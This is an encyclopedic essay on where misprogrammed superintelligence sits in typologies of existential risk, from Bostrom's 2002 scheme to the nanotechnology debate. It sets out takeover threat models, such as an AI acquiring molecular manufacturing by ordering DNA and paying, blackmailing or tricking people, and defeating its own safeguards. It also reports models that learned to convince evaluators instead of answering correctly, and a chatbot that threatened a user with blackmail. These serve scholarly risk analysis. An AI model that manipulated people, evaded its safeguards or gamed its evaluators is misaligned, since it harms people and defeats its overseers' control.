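# Misprogrammed Superintelligence in Typologies of Existential Risk

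## What typologies of existential risk sort

An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out, or that it permanently and drastically loses its potential. Lists of such risks include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. A typology sorts these risks into kinds by a stated feature, such as what causes them or how they end. Since about 2000, the lists have consistently included a machine far more intelligent than people that pursues goals its makers did not mean to give it. Where this risk belongs in a typology depends on the feature a writer sorts by and on what the writer means by words such as "risk", "accident" and "programmed".

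### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk using two scales, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which may be one person, a locality or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would be harmed, and a harm is either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Terminal harms include death and damage that permanently cripples the victims. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would fall outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

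Typologies differ in which risks they include. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) covers only extinction risks. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) covers events that could kill a significant part of humanity, whether or not they are existential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Lists of existential risks tend to mix the first two, including both events, such as nuclear war, and possible causes of events, such as badly programmed superintelligence.

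Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition does not specify how it would be built. Misalignment is the current term for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it slightly more broadly, as a conflict with the intentions, values or norms of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Misalignment does not require superintelligence, or even much harm. One of the assessment's examples is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, which nobody had intended it to do.

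Misuse, also called malicious use, is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. Writers usually pair it with accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define an accident more narrowly, as a harm that people foresaw as a possibility but did not intend. If the people involved had no idea of the danger, they call the risk "unseen" instead. Negligence is hard to classify under any of these definitions. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes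 accidents and still blame Boeing. The safest reading of "accident" is therefore that nobody intended the harm, whether or not someone is to blame for it.

### Origin, mechanism, speed and final state

A typology of existential risk can sort scenarios by origin (who or what starts the harm), mechanism (how the harm grows and spreads until it threatens everyone), speed, or the final state of the world. These features are largely independent, so a single scenario gets several labels.

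Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a similar case, in which an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and becomes an agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. They call it an unseen risk in its origin, because a small group sets it off without knowing the danger. They call it a leverage risk in how it grows, because the damage reaches a global scale in a few large steps, though they allow that it might instead cascade through many smaller ones. They call it an agency risk in how it reaches the last survivors, because the AI is deliberately trying to reach everyone. None of the three labels is specific to AI, and the agency class would also include human exterminators or hostile aliens.

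Nuclear war shows that the same mechanism of extinction can have different origins. If a faulty warning system leads a state to launch, and the smoke then ruins the climate, the extinction counts as an accident under the same typology. If a conventional war escalates to a nuclear one, it counts as conflict, though the weapons are identical. Avin and colleagues observe that an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war are unrelated causes, yet each could block sunlight for long enough to starve much of the world. Preventing these disasters takes three separate programmes, but research on producing food without much sun could help people survive all three.

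Speed has received less attention as a way of sorting risks, perhaps because so many writers assumed that catastrophe would be sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Kasirzadeh, holds that a true existential catastrophe is by its nature a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one, in which many lesser disruptions from AI weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse with no recovery. The superintelligence that escapes control is the standard decisive case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that whether a process is fast depends on how quickly people can respond, so better institutions could turn a fast risk into a slower one without any change in the hazard.

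The final state matters most if the concern is the loss of the future. Bostrom's four categories from 2002 (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) sort risks mainly by final state. A superintelligence with a faulty goal might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive in a world it has arranged for some trivial purpose. Sorting only by outcome would put these two cases in different categories, even though they have the same cause.

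### Three tests of a scheme

Many schemes are possible, so judging them requires a standard. A good scheme puts every case in exactly one class, and its classes call for different remedies, since otherwise there is little reason to divide the cases.

The most reliable way to cover every case is to use a decision tree, a method from safety engineering. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell did this for harms from AI in *TASRA* (2023). Each branch is a yes-or-no question, so every case ends up at some leaf. Bostrom used an easier method, giving each of his categories an entry for "something unforeseen". This makes the list complete, but one can say nothing about the cases in that entry. The division into misuse and accident has no such entry and leaves some cases out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the argument that European railways helped to bring on the First World War because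 their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still debate this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war without anyone misusing them and without the trains malfunctioning.

Overlap between categories is hard to avoid. A decision tree prevents it only when each question has a definite answer, and questions about intention often do not. Bostrom conceded that the distinction between accidental and deliberate catastrophe "can become blurred". For example, states deliberately build nuclear arsenals and keep them on hair-trigger alert, which makes accidental war possible. A state may even gain by making its own control systems risky, if the risk frightens an opponent. Numerical boundaries do not help much either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate risks that a few people can trigger from risks that need many. They put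 the boundary around a hundred thousand or a million people and accept that cases near it will resemble both classes.

Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only so far as it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. In their deliberately silly example, all AI harms are sorted by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which puts every harm in exactly one category but teaches nothing. The categories of misuse and accident do well by this standard, despite their gaps. Fear of misuse leads to proposals for reviewing research before publication and for keeping powerful systems away from people who would misuse them, and fear of accidents leads engineers to make systems easier to inspect and less likely to fail in new circumstances.

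A scheme that passes both logical tests can still be worthless, and one that fails a test can be useful. Avin and colleagues wanted "comprehensiveness and minimal overlap" for their list of the systems on which human survival depends, but acknowledged that the systems overlap. Ocean acidity, for example, is tied to the carbon cycle. This overlap does little to weaken their finding about food. Remedies deserve the most weight of the three, and writers still disagree about whether differences in remedies justify separating catastrophes driven by AI agents from those driven by people.

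### Goals that people write and goals that machines learn

People worried about machines getting out of control long before these typologies existed. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote of machines dominating humanity in 1863, and Karel Čapek took up the theme in 1920. Around 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that intelligent machines might eventually take control. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, was more exact in 1960, warning that "the purpose put into the machine" might not be the one people really wanted. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good considered an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, Good reasoned, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make,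 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reasonably regard most of the thought on the subject before 2000 as highly speculative. But the later entry, misprogrammed superintelligence, combines the wrong goal that Wiener had described with the overwhelming ability that Good had imagined.

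In 2002, Bostrom used the heading "badly programmed superintelligence". The phrase reflects how researchers then commonly pictured an advanced AI, as a rational agent pursuing an explicit objective by whatever means it calculated to be best. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated the machine's benevolence as a matter of design features and cognitive architecture. According to a later summary, the system in that design values its "supergoals" for themselves, while a subgoal is only a belief that some event leads towards a supergoal. Friendliness was to be the only supergoal at the top.

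On this view, the mistake lies in the goals that the makers give the system. In Bostrom's example, they wrongly promote a subgoal to a supergoal. Kasirzadeh retells a thought experiment, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that illustrates the result. People ask an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it seizes the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. People want many things besides a proof, but an AI with the proof as its supreme goal gives those other things no weight.

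Rewriting the goal may only move the fault. Burden and colleagues discuss Bostrom's example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, with the planet as raw material. Suppose its makers instead tell it to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. The machine can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to count again, and then to turn the planet into counting equipment. The difficulty is real, but it lies in the wording of a goal that somebody wrote, so in principle somebody could find the bad line and correct it.

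Not everyone around 2000 expected to program the whole goal by hand. In Yudkowsky's design, the machine would refine its notion of friendliness from experience, though people would still design the structure in which it did so. After 2012, when faster hardware made large neural networks practical, this was no longer a good description of how the leading systems were made. Developers of such a network choose the training data and a way of scoring its outputs, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the scores. Any goal the finished system has is somewhere in those numbers, but nobody wrote it there, and the developers cannot fully predict what the system will do.

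Goals can now go wrong in two places, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment on each. Goal misspecification is a fault in what people ask for or reward. In one study, researchers trained AI systems with feedback on their answers, hoping for more correct ones. The systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not give more correct answers. This is still Wiener's problem, because the training rewarded approval instead of truth. Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in what the system learns, and it can happen even when the reward is exactly right. In another study, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the agent was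 not rewarded more for learning the intended goal.

A misprogrammed superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could arise in either way. The word "misprogrammed" fits misspecification fairly well but fits the coin example badly, because there is no faulty instruction to find. The remedy there would have to be more varied training, or some way to discover what the system has learned before it meets a situation where the difference between the learned and intended goals matters.

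This also makes it harder to classify risks by origin. A disaster caused by a hand-written goal originates in a programmer's error, but if the goal was learned, whoever classifies the disaster has to decide which human act counts as the start: the choice of data, the scoring rule, or the decision to use a system whose goals nobody could check. The classification may also change with time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called their murderous AI agent an unseen risk in 2020 on the grounds that no known learning algorithm could behave like that. By their definitions, the same catastrophe becomes an accident once developers foresee the danger and go ahead without intending the harm.

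## AI compared with nanotechnology, 1986 to 2008

Bostrom's 2002 paper, which described a badly programmed superintelligence, also had two entries for nanotechnology, one for deliberate misuse and one for accidents. The same people were thinking about both technologies. Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and he thanked several writers on that subject for their comments. Some of the categories and arguments in the debate about superintelligence came from their older debate about nanotechnology. For a time, nanotechnology was also part of the explanation of how an AI could destroy the world.

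### Gray goo, accidents and malice

Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that builds objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described "replicating assemblers", molecular machines that could make many products, including copies of themselves. Copying would make them cheap, since one assembler would become about a billion after thirty doublings. It would also make them dangerous if they could survive in the wild. In a passage that Robert Freitas quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as gray goo, though Freitas thought "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, was a more proper name.

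In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) complained that the public had misread him. He pointed out that the original book had explained why sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and would be "useful but harmless". But the book had also warned that assemblers could be dangerous, so its readers did not invent that idea.

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in the year the book appeared. In *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute describes the problems it hoped to avoid as "careless or malicious misuse" and "unintended consequences". A chapter on its website, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, has a similar division in its title. The chapter was partly meant to direct scarce attention away from trivial or illusory problems and towards real ones.

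Bostrom kept the division in 2002 and considered accidents the smaller concern, because engineers have many ways to prevent them. They could avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. These precautions would not stop someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere. Bostrom expected a destructive nanobot to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period in which the weapon existed and the defence did not. He also expected the technology to be hard to police, since it needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories.

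AI was part of the discussion from the start. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, and in the foreword Minsky imagined building intelligent machines from trillions of microscopic processors. Minsky also chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, and Drexler recalled in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the two discussed AI safety around 1990. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, presented at a Foresight conference in 1997, argued that nanotechnology and "artificial general intelligence" both had implications far beyond what American military planners had in mind. His subject was conflict between states, and Bostrom cites him for the argument that molecular manufacturing would be less stable than nuclear weapons because rivals would have stronger reasons to keep arming and, in a crisis, to strike first.

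### Self-replication as the shared danger

The comparison reached a larger public in spring 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems (Joy, 2000). Joy wrote that his unease began the day he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in autumn 1998. He grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products could all copy themselves. He argued that a bomb explodes only once, whereas "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

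Joy also thought these technologies were far more accessible than nuclear weapons. They would not require large facilities or rare raw materials, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a disaster by accident or on purpose. He called this possibility "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Some early readers focused instead on an extract about human control of machines that Joy had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The Register (2000) objected that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. That reading seems fair, but the extract is closer to the later worry about superintelligence. If self-replication is the danger, a robot belongs on the list for the same reason as an engineered microbe, and the robot's goals hardly matter.

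Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### How far the analogy holds

Self-replicating machines and self-improving ones share a pattern of growth. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in which each fission caused, on average, 1.0006 further fissions. About 1,200 generations passed in two minutes, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is roughly two, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died away. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might cross a similar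 threshold, after which each improvement would lead to slightly more than one further improvement. The comparison shows how steady work could produce a sudden jump, but it does not establish where the threshold for AI lies, or whether there is one.

In other respects a replicator is a much simpler danger. In their chapter on nanotechnology in the same book, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder listed what one would need in order to live in the wild. It would have to copy itself, survive, move about, find raw materials, turn them into parts and power, and carry a computer large enough to hold its own blueprint. A replicator that lacked any one of these abilities could not spread, so an engineer can make it safe by leaving one out. Because the machine has no goals, it will not try to replace the missing ability.

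Even an outbreak would be a matter of finding and destroying the replicators. Phoenix and Treder, drawing on Freitas, reasoned that most of the time needed to destroy a replicator is spent finding it, and that replicators are easier to find when there are more of them, so a fixed number of cleanup robots could keep up constant pressure on a growing population. The replicators would not devise ways to defeat the cleanup, but Phoenix and Treder warned that it might still be difficult or impossible.

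A superintelligence might look for ways around its own safeguards. Yudkowsky wrote that "no system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security". He advised programmers to assume that the AI could read and rewrite all of its own code, and to treat every safeguard as secondary to building an AI that does not want to harm people.

Tests are also less informative about a planner than about a nanobot. An engineer can check whether a nanobot stops working without its special chemical. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with planners using Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to make that happiness their basic motive. While such an AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things that please people, so it appears to work. Once it is far more intelligent and has its own nanotechnology, it might find that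 tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces satisfy the same recogniser, and fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's comparison with a simple image classifier did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, since in his design people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This answers the objection only while people can still correct the machine.

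Superintelligence has more in common with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology than with gray goo. When a terrorist releases nanobots, the terrorist supplies the goal and the cunning, and the nanobots supply the ability to cause widespread harm. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would supply all three, even though no person had intended the harm, so it is hard to place in a typology that divides risks into accidents and malicious acts.

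### Which technology should come first

Relinquishment works only if everyone complies. Bostrom did not expect that, so in 2002 he proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans are seldom perfectly enforced. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with nanobots that replicate in the wild. People can, however, affect how fast various technologies develop and, to some extent, in what sequence. Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce other dangers. For nanotechnology, this would mean putting defences in place before many independent powers had the means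 of attack.

Bostrom then applied the idea to superintelligence. He held that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever happened. Early superintelligence could give advice on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the gap between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought it would be better to have superintelligence first. He allowed one main exception, for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading (copying a human mind from a brain to a computer), because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

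The argument depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence, an 80 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology unaided, and a 95 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology with a superintelligence's help. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 per cent. But if the delay gives researchers time to learn how to specify an AI's goals, the chance of surviving superintelligence might rise to 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving both would then be 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 per cent. Bostrom does not consider this possibility in his short discussion of which technology should come first.

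Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in 2008 but stated it more carefully. He thought AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help them deal with AI. But the AI he wanted first was "Friendly AI", a machine with the right goals, and he thought laying the foundations for one would take years. His preference therefore doesn't support building a superintelligence quickly by whatever method works.

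He also argued that choosing which technology to develop first is more practical than giving one up. A single well-funded group can speed up a desirable technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and giving one up tends to need unanimity, which he considered unworkable. He doubted the usual plan of building nanotechnological defences first, because attack usually requires less sophistication than defence. People had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and they used smallpox in war before there was a vaccine.

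### Cheap computing and a means of acting

Yudkowsky also wanted nanotechnology to come later because it might make superintelligence more dangerous by making computers too powerful. He thought people should ask how much understanding an AI's builders need, rather than how much hardware, because the understanding required falls as hardware improves. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through enormous amounts of trial and error and no understanding. More computing power therefore makes it easier to build an AI by brute force, but does not obviously help anyone give it the right goals.

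In Yudkowsky's scenario, a well-meaning international consortium develops nanotechnology, prevents accidental releases, sets up defences against malicious replicators and restricts the most dangerous equipment. Molecular computers still become widely available because they are among the easiest and apparently safest products to make. Someone then uses them to build an AI without understanding it, and the AI destroys humanity. Yudkowsky did not expect limits on supercomputers to prevent this for long, because laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers.

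The scenario is hard to classify by technology. Nanotechnology makes the catastrophe possible, but a badly designed AI kills humanity even though every precaution against gray goo and nanoweapons has succeeded. An estimate of the danger from nanotechnology would have to include some of the danger from AI or leave out one of nanotechnology's worst effects.

Yudkowsky also described how an AI, once built, might use nanotechnology. He asked people to imagine a mind running a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it. It would therefore have a strong reason to find faster tools instead of relying on human hands to carry out its orders, as people often assume it would have to. Molecular machines suit the purpose because their basic operations are very fast and atoms are ready-made parts for building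 more of them.

Yudkowsky sketched one route to molecular manufacturing, which he said he had only imagined. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs and orders the corresponding DNA from commercial laboratories. It then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing what arrives. The result is a crude molecular system that takes instructions and builds better ones. Drexler had also expected engineered proteins and DNA structures to lead to molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky supposed that the process might take about a week, or some 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI. The AI could then rearrange the solar system to suit its goals, and people would die unless those goals took account of them. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but that it can use your atoms for something else.

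This account makes the argument about AI easier to doubt, because scientists disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, called Drexler's self-replicating machines impossible, and Drexler answered that Smalley had refuted only the popular caricature. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that people could calculate some of the technology's expected performance in theory but not predict it with confidence. Anyone who thought nanotechnology was fantasy could reasonably think the same of an AI that won by using it. Yudkowsky himself had warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes it more convincing.

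He replied that the AI does not need this particular tool. He mentioned that there "may be other ways" to build fast manipulators, and wrote that if one path is closed, the AI takes another. Elsewhere in the chapter, the first powerful AI stops its rivals through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or exceptional skill at manipulating people. At least one of several methods is more likely to work than any particular one. With five independent routes to power, each 10 per cent likely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 41 per cent. But the routes are probably not independent, since all of them fail if the AI is less capable than Yudkowsky supposed, or if people notice it in time.

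The reply is sound, but it shows only that a superintelligence could gain decisive power, not that it could do so within a week. Without molecular machines or something equally fast, an AI has to work through factories, markets and people, and much of what it does happens slowly enough for people to follow. A critic who rejects nanotechnology therefore still has to address the risk from AI, but can reasonably expect more warning.

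### From gray goo to war

By 2008 the leading writers on nanotechnology had largely given up the accidental "grey goo" disaster that made the field famous. In June 2004 Drexler and Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. According to the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler accepted that large-scale molecular manufacture does not need self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to an "overactive fear".

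The new design was a nanofactory, a machine of a kilogram or more that assembles products from simple chemicals under computer control. Phoenix and Treder expected it to make its own weight in products within hours, which could include another nanofactory. Manufacturing capacity could still grow exponentially, perhaps doubling every few days once the supporting equipment was included. But a nanofactory would have almost none of the abilities a replicator needs in the wild. Phoenix and Treder saw no risk that anyone would make free-living replicators by accident. An irresponsible hobbyist or an apocalyptic sect might still make them on purpose, though they would be of little use to an army.

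The main risks in their chapter were global war and dictatorship, and they considered it highly probable that at least one would happen before 2100. Deterrence had worked in the Cold War partly because there were only two main rivals, and because nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect. Many states could build nanofactories, and a smuggler could hide a small one more easily than a stick of gum. Countries that made everything at home would trade less and so have less reason to keep the peace. A lead of a few months might be decisive, which would tempt the leading country to disarm all the others by force and could leave a single government ruling the world. They admitted that their case for instability needed careful scrutiny, since a false belief in it could provoke a needless first strike.

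People cause these catastrophes by using nanotechnology out of ambition and fear. Phoenix and Treder discussed AI only briefly, as a likely result of better computers, and referred readers to Yudkowsky for the danger of badly chosen goals. In the two chapters, the concern about nanotechnology had become mainly how governments would use it, while the concern about AI was still what the machine itself would do.

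In July of the same year, a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford provided some numbers. The organisers passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
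|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI had the highest extinction estimates of any specific risk in the survey, higher than all wars combined (4 per cent) and the biggest engineered pandemic (2 per cent). The median for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. The estimate for nanotechnology accidents was a tenth of that for nanotechnology weapons, in line with what Bostrom, Phoenix and Treder had written. For AI, the median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Respondents may have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, although medians from separate questions cannot establish this.

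The survey results are weak evidence about the risks themselves. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and the report does not give the sample size. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected cognitive biases to have affected the rest.

The survey asked separately about nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, but it asked only one question about all deaths caused by superintelligent AI. A respondent could have been thinking of a machine with the wrong goals, or of a government using an obedient machine to kill its enemies. The 5 per cent figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate for misprogrammed superintelligence alone.

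### How nanotechnology left the lists

Nanotechnology lost its place because of politics, delay and the withdrawal of its best-known scenario. Drexler partly blamed American science policy. When the United States began a large nanotechnology programme in 2001, most of the researchers it supported worked on particles, coatings and similar materials. They did not want the public to associate them with monsters, and by his account they dismissed molecular manufacturing altogether, making the subject taboo for a decade. Drexler was a party to this dispute, so others might describe it differently.

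Drexler's own correction did not sustain interest in the risks of nanotechnology either. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and complained that a newspaper had reported that he now saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and then, two sentences later, that he considered powerful non-replicating weapons a far more serious danger. He still took the weapons seriously, but they lacked the novelty of gray goo, and a list of risks may already cover them under war.

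Molecular manufacturing also did not arrive. Phoenix and Treder had thought it plausible before 2020 if a programme costing between $100 million and $1 billion began around 2010. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the subject, little attention from universities and no consensus that the technology was feasible. Yudkowsky's point about hardware and understanding turned out not to depend on molecular computers, since ordinary chips were enough for large neural networks.

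In 2018 Drexler remarked that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true. Two years later, Toby Ord's table of existential risks listed AI but not nanotechnology.

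## Badly programmed superintelligence in Bostrom's 2002 typology

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a superintelligence with faulty goals under extinction, again as a ruler of the future, and again in a footnote, where it holds humanity back without killing anyone. It appears in several places because Bostrom sorted risks mainly by the state they leave the world in, and one machine could lead to several different states. The paper's two entries for nanotechnology are both under extinction.

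### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. He defined the four categories as follows:

- A bang is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth in a relatively sudden disaster, which results from an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
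- A crunch permanently prevents humankind from developing into posthumanity, although human life continues in some form.
- A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- A whimper starts with a posthuman civilisation, which then changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared, or exist only to a minuscule degree of what was possible.

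Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings that people might one day become, technologically enhanced to have much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. He counts failing to reach it as an existential disaster. A peaceful world that stayed at today's level of technology forever would therefore be a crunch, which may seem strange to someone who sees no special value in enhancement.

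Most cases can be sorted by asking whether intelligent life survives, if so whether a posthuman civilisation arises, and whether that civilisation is narrow from the beginning or loses its value over time. None of these questions is about causes. The definition of a bang mentions accidents and deliberate acts, but Bostrom's list of bangs also includes asteroid impacts and natural diseases, which are neither.

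The same cause can therefore produce disasters in different categories. An all-out nuclear war is a bang if it kills everyone, and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild an advanced society. A repressive world government is a crunch if it stops technological progress, and a shriek if it allows posthumanity but only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. A physics experiment that made the vacuum of space collapse would be a bang if people did it on Earth. If aliens did it after humanity had spread across many galaxies, Bostrom would call it a whimper, because the destruction would take so long to reach everyone.

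The scheme has no category for the slow extinction of ordinary human beings. It would be too gradual for a bang, human life would not continue as in a crunch, and there would be no posthuman civilisation as in a shriek or a whimper. Bostrom mentioned one such case, a gradual loss of human fertility, but only as a candidate bang that he considered too unlikely to list. The gap matters for AI because machines might crowd people out over centuries instead of killing them in a day.

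Bostrom admitted that classifying a future as a shriek requires first deciding what is desirable. In his extreme example, a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now. A delay of eighty years before an otherwise excellent posthuman future would then be a shriek, because almost all of those people would be dead, and the 150,000 deaths a day around 2002 would already be part of the disaster. He left open the question of what is desirable.

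Advanced AI, or a human mind running on a computer, appears in these places:

| Scenario | Place in the paper | Whose goals shape the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone | Bangs, fourth of eleven | The machine's, because of its makers' mistake |
| A badly programmed superintelligence holds humanity back | Footnote to the crunches | The machine's, because of its makers' mistake |
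| One self-enhancing upload takes over | Shrieks, first of four | Those of a former human being |
| A flawed superintelligence takes over | Shrieks, second of four | The machine's, because of its makers' mistake |
| A small group rules through the first superintelligence | Shrieks, third of four | The group's |
| Competition among uploads and machines erodes what we value | Whimpers, first of three | Nobody's in particular |
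| Human-level robots exterminate people in a war | Footnote to the shrieks | Not stated |

### Fourth on the list of bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Engineered diseases were fifth, gray goo sixth, and asteroids and comets tenth. He meant the order as a starting point for discussion and gave no probabilities for individual entries, though he thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

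The entry is only a few sentences long. People might give the first superintelligence the wrong goals by mistake, and it might then wipe out humanity if its intelligence made it powerful enough. In Bostrom's example, someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The machine gives weight only to the answer, as in Minsky's thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis.

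The argument has three steps: the makers choose the wrong goals for the machine, those goals give it a reason to kill everyone, and it is able to do so. Bostrom openly assumed the last step and supported the other two only with his example and a reference to Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. He argued more fully in his entry on nanotechnology weapons, where he gave reasons why the technology would be hard to regulate. A sceptic in 2002 could fairly have said that Bostrom named the danger from AI but did little to establish it.

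Fourth place also understates how much of the paper's total risk comes from misprogrammed machines, because the ranking covers only extinction. Among the shrieks, which he thought had a substantial probability, Bostrom ranked second a machine that takes over but keeps people alive. Calculating the total risk from misprogrammed machines would require adding their shares of the risk across several lists, but he gave no numbers for those shares.

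### Rule by a machine, a person or a group

Bostrom's entry on flawed superintelligence, listed among the shrieks, has only one sentence, in which a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals. He did not describe life under this machine. Since a shriek requires some form of posthumanity, he may have imagined enhanced people living in a world that the machine had arranged badly. Or he may have counted the machine itself as a form of posthumanity. This second reading raises the question of whether an AI counts as surviving intelligent life, which is important in later typologies.

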